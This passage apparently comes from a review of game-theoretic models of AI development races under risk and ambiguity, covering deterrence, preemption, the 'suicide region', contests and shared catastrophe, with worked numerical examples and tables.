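Sanaei (2021), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, found a similar tension in nuclear disputes, although his model includes only risk, not ambiguity. A state without nuclear weapons decides whether to threaten a state that has them, and any fighting may lead to an unauthorized nuclear strike. A higher chance of such a strike makes the first state less willing to start a dispute. But if it does start one, the nuclear state is less willing to respond, because its leaders fear losing control of their own weapons. Sanaei found support for both predictions in records of disputes since the Second World War, but he had to estimate the risk of an unauthorized strike indirectly.

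In Sanaei's model, the nuclear state knows the chance of an unauthorized strike, while the attacker knows only how that chance is distributed. The attacker averages the possibilities, so only the average affects its decision. If the attacker used maxmin instead, it would act on the highest chance it took seriously, while the nuclear state would still rely on the true figure. Ambiguity would make the threat more frightening to the attacker without making the nuclear state more cautious.

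An AI developer may be in a similar position if it knows how carefully it is working and its rival does not. But developers also lack a trustworthy estimate of how likely their own AI is to escape. To the extent that both sides share this ambiguity, a developer that threatens to keep racing may be as frightened by the prospect as its rival is.

Carlson and Dacey (2010), in *A Note on Second Order Probabilities in the Traditional Deterrence Game*, raise the issue of probabilities about probabilities in a standard model where neither side knows everything about the other. These second-order probabilities do not by themselves model ambiguity aversion, because an expected-utility player averages them into a single probability.

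### When a greater danger strengthens deterrence

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, worked out when the danger of accidental nuclear war helps a defender and when it helps a challenger. His model also contains only risk, since both sides know how likely such a war is. A defender first decides how strongly to arm. The challenger may then try to take a disputed asset, and the defender either gives it up or fights. A nuclear exchange can occur at any moment during the fighting.

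Let f be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. In a simplified case where both sides value the asset at v and have the same costs, and with units chosen so that one constant drops out of Schram's formulas, deterrence requires two things:

- The challenger must expect to lose by fighting, so f must be at least v/k.
- The defender must be willing to fight, so f must be at least 1 − v/k.

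Here k is the loss from fighting per unit of time, including the nuclear hazard multiplied by the harm of a nuclear exchange. A higher hazard raises k, which makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

Schram's result can be extended to an unknown hazard and maxmin states. Suppose k is 10 when the hazard is known, and 11 at the highest hazard that an ambiguity-averse state considers. The defender then needs at least these chances of winning to deter the challenger:

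| Who faces and dislikes the ambiguity | High stakes (v = 6) | Low stakes (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Challenger only | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Defender only | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Ambiguity helps the defender when both sides care a great deal about the asset, because the defender is already willing to fight and the ambiguity deters the challenger. When they care less, it is unclear whether the defender would fight, and ambiguity may make it back down first. In Schram's model, a higher hazard always makes war less common, either because the challenger stays away or because the defender gives in.

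In Schram's model, high stakes for both sides favor the state making the threat. This may not hold in an AI race, where the stakes are also high, because the model covers disputes in which neither side's survival depends on the asset. Governments that see advanced AI as a matter of survival may accept dangers that would deter them in such a dispute.

Fear of the hazard can also make a state act more forcefully, because in Schram's model evenly matched wars last longest and so leave the most time for an accident. If the hazard is 0.1 in the same units, an evenly matched war has about a 2.4% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with 0.9% for a war that the defender has a 90% chance of winning. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to crush the Hungarian uprising in 1956 instead of showing restraint. In an earlier model by Robert Powell, adding forces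 always increases the danger, so the model predicts restraint in such cases.

By analogy, a state that fears a long, close AI race might try to get far ahead quickly. This would reduce the danger only if the danger comes from the length of the race. If it comes from speed, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, moving faster would increase it.

### Choosing an action that can survive errors

*Uncertainty and Deterrence* (Ben-Haim, 2016) models uncertainty without probabilities. Under its rule, robust satisficing, a decision-maker first sets the worst outcome she can accept. She then chooses the action that keeps the outcome within that limit for the largest error in her estimates, even if another action looks better on her best estimates.

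Ben-Haim uses the rule to explain how deterrence can fail even when both sides' best estimates favor peace. Not attacking may look better, but its outcome may also be harder to predict because the enemy might strike first. If a government can accept moderately heavy damage and wants to rule out anything worse, attacking may be the more robust choice. He illustrates this with Israel's decision to attack in June 1967, without claiming that Israeli leaders reasoned this way.

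The rule can be applied to a state that expects its rival to race. On its best estimates the joint danger is 15% and the lone danger 8%, so joining the race means an expected loss of 1.35 and pausing means a loss of 1.64. Suppose the joint estimate is less reliable, so that it could be off by four percentage points for every one point of error in the lone estimate. The state's choice then depends on the largest expected loss it can accept:

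| Largest acceptable loss | Error in the joint estimate it can withstand by racing | By pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 2.8 points | None | Race |
| 1.70 | 3.9 points | 3.0 points | Race |
| 2.00 | 7.2 points | 18.0 points | Pause |

The state that can accept less loss takes the greater risk. If its limit is 1.60, the loss from pausing exceeds it even if the estimates are exactly right, so only racing could keep the loss low enough. Officials who think falling behind is unacceptable reason in a similar way. A state that could accept falling behind would pause, because the loss from pausing is easier to predict.

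Robust satisficing can therefore disagree with maxmin. If the joint estimate could be off by up to seven points, the worst expected loss is 1.98 from racing and 1.78 from pausing, so a maxmin state pauses. Under the same uncertainty, a robust-satisficing state that must keep its loss at or below 1.70 races, although neither action guarantees this.

Ben-Haim's method is for a single decision-maker and does not predict how a rival would respond, which is a serious gap in a game of chicken. If both states consider falling behind unacceptable, each may choose to race as the more robust action, leading to a race whose danger neither can estimate.

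## Does ambiguity slow a race when catastrophe would hit everyone?

In the earlier games, each state chose once between racing and pausing. Developers also have to decide when to stop testing an AI and deploy it, and a rival may deploy first if they wait. Economists call this a preemption race. A shared catastrophe may not deter anyone in such a race, because a player who waits still suffers if the rival's AI fails. The same was true in the race-or-pause game when a state was sure its rival would race.

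### Leading and following

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in 2025 and which he revised in May 2026, the finance scholar David Tan models two players racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. As before, D is the harm that loss of control does to each player. The model adds four quantities:

- **π** is the probability that the deployed AI is safe, so p = 1 − π. It rises with the time spent on safety research.
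- **V** is the value of a safe AGI, which changes randomly over time and tends to grow.
- **I** is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.
- **S** is the follower's share of V if the leader's AI is safe. Tan expects it to be close to zero.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to deploy first once leading is worth more than following. The expected harm, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is a threshold for V:

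V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If I is 1, S is 0 and π is 0.7, each player wants to deploy first once V passes 1.43, whether D is 1 or 1,000.

He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike normally survives. The payoff from waiting is therefore about zero, and the threshold for striking is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. With the same numbers and D = 10, the threshold is 5.71, and it rises with D.

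The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters because an unsafe AI does not deliver the prize. If π falls from 0.7 to 0.35, the threshold doubles to 2.86. In a commentary for the Lowy Institute, Tan writes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk", which is more than his equations support.

In another respect, Tan's equations understate his case. He describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but with S at zero, a follower whose rival deploys a safe AI gets nothing. The race-or-pause game included a penalty L for losing to a rival's safe AI. Adding that penalty here lowers the threshold for deploying by L, so with an L of 1, a player would want to deploy once V passed 0.43.

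### The suicide region

A player may prefer leading to following and still expect to lose by it. Leading has a positive expected value only if V is above a second threshold, which Tan calls the survival threshold:

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

This threshold does depend on D. With π at 0.7, S at 0 and D at 10, it is 5.71. When V is between 1.43 and 5.71, players deploy although they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". At a V of 3, for example, leading is worth −1.9 and following is worth −3.

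A larger D leaves the first threshold where it is and raises the second, so the region grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan's own condition for the region to exist still contains V, which should have dropped out. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, gives a cleaner one:

(1 − π)D > IS/(1 − 2S).

If the follower gets no share, any expected harm satisfies this condition. If the follower gets a tenth of V and D is 10, the region disappears only when π exceeds 98.75%.

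A social planner choosing for both players would wait even longer, because it would count both players' losses from a catastrophe, while the leader counts only its own. With the same numbers, Tan's formula gives the planner a threshold of 10.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. These firms too will race when the expected value is negative, but only once there are more than a critical number of them. Dziuda, a co-author, explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

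### Would the rival deploy anyway?

The cancellation assumes that the follower's payoff is the right comparison, which is true only if the rival deploys when a player waits. Tan acknowledges this when he compares his model with that of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries decide whether to race at all. In Tan's model, the players are already racing, and he treats the opponent's acceleration as the default.

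Suppose instead that a rival will deploy with probability q if the player waits, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. With S at zero, the threshold becomes

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the player waits (q) | Threshold when π = 0.7 and D = 10 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.43 |
| 90% | 1.86 |
| 50% | 3.57 |
| 0% | 5.71 |

The size of the catastrophe matters again if there is any chance that the rival will hold back. These figures probably understate the case for waiting, since a player who waits keeps the option of deploying later. Tan leaves the value of that option to future research.

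Uncertainty about the rival can restore the cancellation. A maxmin player who thinks q could be anywhere from 50% to 100% evaluates waiting at the worst value, 100%. She therefore acts as if Tan's premise were true, without believing it, and deploys at 1.43.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, and it shows how much the premise can matter. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm starts slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. The leader gets 0.340 per unit of its current profit if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.345 if it races from the start, so it races. The same firms, facing the same danger, have another equilibrium in which both keep pace with safety research, and each can hold back because it expects the other to do so. If they start level, the paper's formulas give each firm 0.40 in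 that equilibrium.

Both equilibria exist in this example because the hazard rate of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. Tan's premise is better supported when the hazard rate is below 0.5, where a lasting joint slowdown is impossible.

One way Fudenberg and Koh sustain a slowdown is with the threat that both firms will race forever if either one stops cooperating. That threat deters little if the first deployment permanently settles the race, as it does in Tan's model. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early stages of a race but not the end, when a laggard sees that its rival is about to deploy and rushes out an unsafe system. His premise that the first deployment settles the race is therefore more plausible for the last few months of a race than for the years before.

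Other work suggests ways firms could stop racing before then. Steg (2015) notes in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that mutual preemption destroys value, and gives general principles for when firms can avoid it. According to the University of Chicago article, a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too. However, Tan's model has no counterpart to the Safe Harmony world of Roussel and colleagues, because waiting does not make the rival's AI safer.

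AI executives have also said they would prefer a slower race. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Like the executives' earlier remarks about a joint pause, these statements are only weak evidence of what they would do.

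### When both players doubt the same technology

Tan's players are risk-neutral and know π. The calculations below apply the standard decision rules to his payoffs and keep his premise that the rival deploys anyway. Suppose I is 1 and S is 0, and both players have two estimates of π, 0.5 and 0.9, and trust them equally. The estimates apply to whichever AI comes first.

An ambiguity-neutral player averages the estimates to 0.7 and deploys once the prize V reaches 1.43. A maxmin player judges both roles by the lower estimate. Leading is then worth 0.5V − 0.5D − 1 and following is worth −0.5D. The catastrophe term is the same in both roles, so it cancels out for her too, but she waits until V reaches 2.0, a prize 40% larger.

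Ambiguity delays her because it makes the prize for going first look smaller without changing the cost. Compared with following, leading gains her πV and costs her I. The prize is worth most if the technology is safe, but she pays I either way, so focusing on the pessimistic estimate of π makes leading less attractive.

For a smooth player, the catastrophe does not cancel out. With an ambiguity aversion a of 1, her threshold rises with D:

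| Harm from catastrophe (D) | Neutral | Smooth, a = 1 | Maxmin | Weight the smooth player puts on π = 0.5 when following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 69% |
| 5 | 1.43 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 98% |

The last column shows why. If D is 10, a follower expects to lose 5 under the gloomy estimate and only 1 under the hopeful one, so the smooth rule puts nearly all the weight on the gloomy estimate. Following doesn't protect the player from the catastrophe, but the prospect of it makes her give more weight to the gloomy estimate, under which the prize is worth less. A maxmin player already puts all her weight on that estimate, so a larger D doesn't change her weights.

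This delay depends on disliking ambiguity. A player who looks only at the hopeful estimate deploys at 1.11, sooner than the neutral player.

If V grew by 20% a year, the delay would last a little under two years, the time V would take to rise from 1.43 to 2.0. Safety research would continue meanwhile, although the calculation holds π fixed. But with D at 10, the maxmin player's own survival threshold is 12, which V would take almost another ten years to reach. Her suicide region runs from 2 to 12, while the neutral player's runs from 1.43 to 5.71. Ambiguity makes her deploy later, and it also makes deployment look worse to her when she does deploy.

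The delay would be longer if the rival might not deploy. With the same two estimates of π, an even chance that the rival deploys, and D equal to 10, the threshold is 3.57 for a neutral player and 7.0 for a maxmin player.

### When only one player is cautious

One cautious player can delay the whole race. If a neutral player knows that its rival uses maxmin and will not deploy while V is below 2.0, it can wait until V is just short of 2.0. It would rather lead than follow at any V above 1.43, but its payoff from leading rises with V, and its rival will not overtake it before then. In the race-or-pause game, by contrast, one state's caution made no difference.

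Hellmann and Thijssen (2016), in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?*, found the same pattern in an investment model with no catastrophe. Two firms can each pay a fixed cost to adopt a new technology, and the first to adopt earns higher profits until the other follows. One firm uses maxmin because it does not trust any estimate of how fast the market will grow.

That firm's worst case can switch from the lowest growth rate to the highest as the market expands. Once the firm has invested, fast growth would bring its competitor into the market sooner, which may hurt it more than slow growth would.

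In the numerical example, the best estimate of growth is 4% a year. As the ambiguous firm's range of possible growth rates widens, it demands a larger market before it will try to go first, and its rival invests just before that point. Once the range is wider than about −0.8% to 8.8%, the ambiguous firm is so hesitant that its rival can invest when it would choose to if nobody could preempt it. With a range from −1% to 9%, the rival, which faces no ambiguity, goes first even if its costs are up to about 35% higher.

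In the published version, Thijssen and Hellmann (2018) conclude that ambiguity reduces the pressure to preempt and can increase a firm's value. This supports the finding that doubt about a shared technology slows a race. It also suggests that the less cautious player will usually be the one to deploy. That could be a problem in an AI race if the same player is also less careful about safety, a possibility neither model considers.

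### When the rival's AI is the greater unknown

So far π has been the same whoever deploys. Tan also considers players who each think their own AI is safer. With S at zero, leading then beats following by

π(own)V − I + D(π(own) − π(rival)).

He calls the last term the savior premium, the value a player sees in keeping a less careful rival from deploying. D no longer cancels, and a larger D now favors racing. If D is 3 and a player puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, its threshold is 0.5, compared with 1.25 if it put both at 0.8. The players who fear catastrophe most are then the most eager to deploy. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have each justified taking part in the race partly by the need for a more responsible developer in the lead.

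If each player believes its own AI is safer, at least one is wrong. Ambiguity can produce the same eagerness without either player being wrong. A developer knows its own training methods, test results and near misses, but may know very little about its rival's. Suppose its estimates of its own π run from 0.6 to 0.8, and its estimates of the rival's run from 0.4 to 1.0. Both ranges have a midpoint of 0.7, so on average it thinks the two are equally safe.

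A neutral player who uses the midpoints still deploys at 1.43, whatever D is. A maxmin player values leading at 0.6V − 0.4D − 1, using the lowest estimate for her own AI, and following at −0.6D, using the lowest estimate for the rival's. Her threshold is

V > (1 − 0.2D)/0.6.

| Harm from catastrophe (D) | Neutral | Smooth, a = 1 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
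| 3 | 1.43 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 0.41 | 0 |

The smooth player here gives equal weight to the two ends of each range. For both kinds of ambiguity-averse player, ambiguity slows the race if D is below about 0.7 and speeds it up if D is higher. This cutoff is half the value of the prize at the neutral threshold, and anyone who takes loss of control seriously would put D far above it. If D is 5, the maxmin player would deploy an AI worth nothing to her just to stop her rival from deploying one she knows less about.

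More generally, a maxmin player's threshold depends on the gap between her lowest estimates for her own AI and for the rival's. If she knew less about her own, the gap would have the opposite effect. With the two ranges swapped, her threshold is (1 + 0.2D)/0.4, which is 4.0 when D is 3. A developer with a new and untested system might be in this position if its rival's models had been open to outside researchers for years.

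The premise that the rival deploys anyway matters even more here. If only one player has these doubts, and it knows that its neutral rival will wait until V reaches 1.43, it can wait almost as long. The race speeds up only if both players have these doubts, or if one cannot tell how long the other will wait. Real developers could easily meet both conditions, since each knows more about its own AI than about the other's, and neither publishes the point at which it would deploy.

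### Inspections, liability and warning shots

Better information about a rival's AI can slow this kind of race. Suppose inspectors examine the rival's AI and narrow the estimates of its π from between 0.4 and 1.0 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Although they have not shown that it is safer on average, the maxmin player's threshold rises from 0.67 to 1.67 when D is 3, because she no longer has a special reason to fear the rival's system. If further research then established that π was exactly 0.7 for both AIs, her threshold would fall to 1.43, because resolving uncertainty about a danger common to both removes a reason to wait.

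Tan proposes a financial penalty that only the leader would pay, so it does not cancel out. A developer would have to deposit money before deploying and would forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification. In Tan's equations, the leader pays the penalty with probability 1 − π, so with a penalty of 3 and no savior premium the threshold is (1 + 3(1 − π))/π. Doubt about a shared technology makes the penalty much more effective. With estimates of 0.5 and 0.9 for π, the penalty raises a neutral player's threshold from 1.43 to 2.71 and a maxmin player's from 2.0 to 5.0.

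Tan makes a related argument in words. He says that a leader facing Knightian uncertainty cannot confidently dismiss the worst outcomes, so a penalty for uncertified deployment should discourage existential disasters as well as smaller ones. He admits that the ideal penalty, twice the harm of a global catastrophe to one player, is more than anyone could deposit, so he combines the penalty with an agreement to share the prize. If the follower received a quarter of V, the neutral threshold would double to 2.86 and the maxmin threshold to 4.0.

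Tan doubts that a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster) would slow the race. It might raise players' estimates of D, but D does not affect his basic threshold, and with a savior premium a larger D speeds up the race. For ambiguity-averse players, the effect depends partly on whose AI caused the disaster.

When D is 2, the maxmin player who trusts her own AI more has a threshold of 1.0. If an accident at the rival's laboratory lowers her worst estimate of the rival AI's π from 0.4 to 0.2, her threshold drops to 0.33. If the accident is at her own laboratory and lowers her worst estimate of her own AI's π from 0.6 to 0.4, her threshold rises from 1.0 to 2.5. A government that sees a foreign AI cause a disaster may therefore conclude that it has to deploy its own sooner, unless it takes the accident as evidence about both AIs.

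## Does ambiguity change how hard rivals race and how much they spend on safety?

Long before it deploys anything, a developer has to decide how much money, computing power and talent to put into getting ahead. Economists study such decisions as contests, in which every competitor uses up resources but only the winner gets the prize.

### Doubt about the rival's effort

The standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, works like a raffle. If a player buys x tickets and her rival buys r, she wins with probability x/(x + r). When the prize is worth V and each ticket costs 1, her expected payoff is

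Vx/(x + r) − x.

One more ticket adds Vr/(x + r)² to her expected winnings. She keeps buying until this falls to 1, the price of a ticket, which happens at x = √(Vr) − r. In the Nash equilibrium between two equal players, each spends V/4. If the prize is worth 100, each spends 25, so together they spend half its value.

With the same prize, her best reply is to spend about 17 against a rival who spends 5, 25 against one who spends 25, and nothing against one who spends 100. Extra effort matters most when the contest is close. Efforts are therefore strategic complements while the rival is behind and substitutes once the rival is ahead, so the earlier rule about how pessimism changes speed is not enough to predict what happens here.

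*Contests with Ambiguity* (Kelsey and Melkonyan, 2018) applies the neo-additive rule to players in a Tullock contest. Pessimists put extra weight on the rival spending as much as possible, and optimists on the rival spending as little as possible. Either way, they give more weight to a lopsided contest, in which their own effort makes less difference. Any ambiguity about the rival therefore lowers both players' effort below the Nash level in a contest between two equals, whatever their mix of optimism and pessimism.

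This changes when there are more contestants. Each of five equal players has a 20% chance of winning and is far behind the other four combined. If she hopes that the others will do very little, the contest looks closer to her and she tries harder. The table applies Kelsey and Melkonyan's formulas to a prize of 100, efforts between 5 and 100, and players who distrust their forecasts by 20%:

| Attitude of all players | Effort of each with two players | With five players |
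|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity | 25.0 | 16.0 |
| Pessimists | 23.0 | 13.4 |
| Optimists | 22.9 | 17.8 |

For the same prize and range of efforts, Kelsey and Melkonyan calculated that ambiguity raises effort when there are between 4 and 16 players, if they put 10% of their distrust on the worst case and the rest on the best. If they put 40% on the worst case, the range narrows to between 5 and 9 players. Players who are pessimistic enough always put in less effort than in the Nash equilibrium. By this reasoning, two optimistic states that cannot predict each other would compete slightly less hard, while half a dozen optimistic laboratories might race harder.

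When ambiguity troubles only one player, both reduce their effort, but she reduces hers more. Suppose a pessimist who distrusts her forecast by 50% faces a neutral rival for the prize of 100. She cuts her effort from 25 to 19, which lets the rival ease off slightly, to 24.6, and still win 56% of the time. Kelsey and Melkonyan state that greater pessimism in one player has the same effect as greater ambiguity, but their formulas support this only if the rival's possible efforts are high enough. In the table, two pessimists try very slightly harder than two optimists.

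People in laboratory contests usually spend more than the Nash equilibrium level, and Kelsey and Melkonyan suggest optimism as a reason. But their model can't explain overspending between two equal players, because it always predicts underspending in that case.

### Doubt about the prize

The value of winning an AI race is also hard to estimate. Suppose two players think the prize could be worth anything from 60 to 140. Ambiguity-neutral players use the midpoint of 100 and spend 25 each. If one becomes a maxmin player, she values the prize at 60, and her best reply to a rival who still spends 25 is 13.7.

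If the rival also uses maxmin, it cuts its effort too. This makes the contest closer, so she raises her effort a little, and they settle at 15 each. Her own doubt about the prize directly lowers her effort, and the rival's doubt partly offsets that drop. *Contests with Ambiguous Prizes* (Deck, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of Tullock contests with these two opposing effects and tests it in a laboratory.

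The experiment measured each participant's attitudes to risk and ambiguity, then compared participants' predicted and actual spending on three kinds of prize: certain, risky with known odds, and ambiguous. Participants invested significantly less in contests for ambiguous prizes than for risky ones. They also invested significantly more when a risky prize replaced a certain one.

Comparing ambiguous prizes with risky ones isolates the effect of ambiguity, which is to reduce effort. This doesn't imply that an uncertain prize attracts less effort than a certain one, because risk increases effort. The losers in these contests lost only what they had spent, whereas an AI race could end in a catastrophe for everyone.

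### When the biggest spender wins

A player who is outspent in a Tullock contest can still win. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins for certain and everyone pays their own bid. In a war of attrition, players keep paying until only one is left, so with two players the winner pays only as much as the loser did.

Stong (2018), in *Ambiguity aversion in the all‐pay auction and war of attrition*, studied maxmin players who know what the prize is worth to themselves but not to their rivals. In the all-pay auction, more ambiguity leads players with low valuations to bid less and those with high valuations to bid more. In the war of attrition, it can lower everyone's bids.

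A small example shows why the two differ. Suppose a player's value for the prize lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely, so the chance that a rival values it below v is v. A maxmin player fears that eager rivals are more common and that this chance could be as low as v². The equilibrium bids are:

| Value of the prize to the player | All-pay, known odds | All-pay, ambiguity | Attrition, known odds | Attrition, ambiguity |
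|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 1.40 | 1.14 |

In the all-pay auction, a player who values the prize at 0.5 bids less because she fears eager rivals and sees little hope of winning. A player who values it at 0.9 would normally beat most rivals comfortably, but she now expects more of them to be close behind her, so she bids more. Average spending in this example does not change.

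In the war of attrition, each player keeps judging how likely the rival is to give up in the next moment. A player who fears eager rivals thinks this less likely at every stage, so she gives up sooner, whatever the prize is worth to her. Baik and Hwang (2021), in *Auction design with ambiguity*, point out that the war of attrition also differs from the all-pay auction in exposing a player to more ambiguity, because the amount she pays if she wins depends on the rival and not only on her own bid.

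Stong gives research contests as one use of the all-pay model, and a crowded market that some firms must leave as one use of the war of attrition. An AI race has features of both, because laboratories commit to data centers years in advance and also lose money each month in the hope of outlasting competitors. To the extent that the race resembles an all-pay auction, doubt about rivals may make the keenest developers race harder instead of slowing everyone down.

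### When the winner and the loser may both perish

None of these contests puts the players in danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines a private prize with a shared catastrophe and estimates how much each contributes to the speed of a race. Three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The sooner one finishes, the better its chance of commercial leadership, but a loss of control at any one destroys the future profits of all three.

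Two things make these laboratories go faster than they would under a common rule. Each hopes to take the prize from the others, and each counts only a third of the danger that the same increase in speed would create if all three made it. Gan compared three cases:

| Case | Time from automated coding to AI that surpasses human experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
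| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who gets the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same speed for all | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of a range, not as an estimate. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If each laboratory must first count all the danger it creates, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, which falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead.

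The contest for a private prize is thus a large part of what drives Gan's laboratories, so contest models are relevant to an AI race. They still leave out the danger that each player's effort adds. Gan does not consider ambiguity, but a simple change to Tullock's contest can show how it might matter. Suppose every unit of effort, by either player, does an expected harm of h to both. A player's payoff becomes

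Vx/(x + r) − x − h(x + r).

A player's choice doesn't affect the harm from her rival's effort, hr, but the harm from her own effort works like a higher price for each ticket. Equal players who agree on h therefore each spend V/(4(1 + h)). Let V be 100 again, and suppose the players trust two estimates of h, 0 and 1, equally. A neutral player uses the average, 0.5, and a maxmin player uses 1.

| Players | Effort of each | Total effort |
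|---|---|---|
| Danger known to be zero | 25.0 and 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Both neutral | 16.7 and 16.7 | 33.3 |
| One neutral, one maxmin | 16.3 and 12.2 | 28.6 |
| Both maxmin | 12.5 and 12.5 | 25.0 |

Doubt about the danger reduces effort in this contest, and one cautious player is enough to lower total effort. Every unit of effort adds danger, so her caution makes both players safer whatever her rival does. She is also less likely to win, with a 43% chance. In the race-or-pause game, her caution made no difference because a second racer added no danger.

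Kelsey and Melkonyan's result for two equally matched rivals also holds under this change. Doubt about the rival still lowers both sides' effort, because spending still has the most effect when the contest is close. The result could fail if a rival racing at top speed would make catastrophe almost certain. A pessimist would then gain little safety by holding back, so she might as well compete for the prize.

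In Gan's model too, each laboratory adds its own danger, so restraint by one laboratory helps, but much less than a rule that binds all three. When one laboratory slows to the pace that rule would set, its rivals also slow down, but not all the way to that pace.

### The most reckless player

One laboratory's caution reduces risk far less if the danger depends on whichever developer takes the fewest precautions. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the Manhattan Project physicists, who wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Their leader, Arthur Compton, reportedly decided to proceed only if the probability was below about three in a million, and the calculated probability was slightly lower.

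Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists had the right model. An early hydrogen bomb later exploded with two and a half times the calculated force because its designers had assumed that one ingredient, lithium-7, was nearly inert.

This worry is about ambiguity, but Polborn's formal model doesn't include any. Its players don't know how far they can loosen the restrictions on a technology before it causes a catastrophe, but they know the probability of catastrophe at each level of looseness, and they maximize expected utility. Each player chooses a level of looseness, x. A higher x makes the technology more powerful and so improves that player's chance of winning, but the highest x anyone chooses determines the danger for everyone.

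A player who is stricter than the loosest rival could therefore relax her restrictions and win more often without adding danger. As a result, all players choose the same x in any equilibrium where they do not randomize. They can sustain a given level only if nobody wants to exceed it. The player who values winning most, relative to the harm of catastrophe, is the first to want to exceed it, so her preferences alone determine which levels the players can sustain.

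Take two players, and let v be the value of winning to the more reckless one, as a fraction of the harm from catastrophe. Let k measure how strongly a technical advantage decides the contest, where a k of 1 gives Tullock's raffle. If the danger rises in proportion to x, the safest equilibrium has a catastrophe risk of

kv/(kv + 2v + 4).

If both players fear catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win (v = 0.1) and k is 3, the risk of catastrophe is 6.7%. If one player's v rises to 0.5, the risk rises to 23%, because the more careful player loosens its restrictions to match the other's. If both players' v is 0.1 but k is 30, so that a slight advantage nearly always wins, the risk is 42%. Having no restrictions is also always an equilibrium.

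Polborn assumes that loosening restrictions has no direct cost. If x stood for costly investment instead, players who cared much less about winning could invest less than the leader, but Polborn expects most of the results to still hold.

#### Recklessness as indifference to ambiguity

A state could be the most reckless in this sense because it values winning most or because it minds ambiguity least. The second possibility is an inference from Polborn's payoffs, not one of Polborn's results.

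Suppose x runs from 0 to 1, and two states each have v = 0.1 and k = 3. They have two estimates of the danger with no restrictions (x = 1), 10% and 50%, and trust them equally. The danger is proportional to x.

- **Both neutral:** they act on the average estimate of 30% and can sustain an x of 0.22. The average estimate of the danger is then 6.7%.
- **Both maxmin:** they act on 50% and can sustain an x of 0.13, which lowers the average estimate of the danger to 4.0%.
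- **One of each:** the neutral state wants to loosen any restrictions tighter than 0.22, and the maxmin state matches it. The average estimate is again 6.7%, although the maxmin state believes it is accepting 11%.

The less ambiguity-averse state thus sets the level of safety for both, even when the two have the same evidence and care equally about winning. If the maxmin state valued winning twice as much, it would be the more reckless one and would want to loosen any restrictions tighter than 0.24. An observer who sees two states with equally weak safety rules therefore cannot tell whether both are bold or one is following the other.

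In this model, doubt about the rival makes a player slightly less cautious, because the player's own restraint may be useless if the rival drops all restrictions. When two neutral states put 20% of the weight on that possibility, x rises from 0.222 to 0.224.

#### Whether more competitors make it worse

Polborn finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors, if nobody values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. When v = 0.1 and k = 3, the risk falls from 6.7% with two players to about 4.5% with five. With more rivals, a small technical advantage is less likely to win, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player who causes it.

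A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper with Bueno de Mesquita and others whose model gives the opposite result. When an industry with a fixed pool of resources splits into more firms, resources shift from safety to speed, and the risk of doom from the resulting AI rises. The models differ in that these firms compete by taking resources away from safety work, while the players in Polborn's earlier model only relax their rules.

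Gan's calculations agree with the later paper. In them, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two laboratories race, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The two later models probably describe leading developers better, since these developers must divide their computing power and staff.

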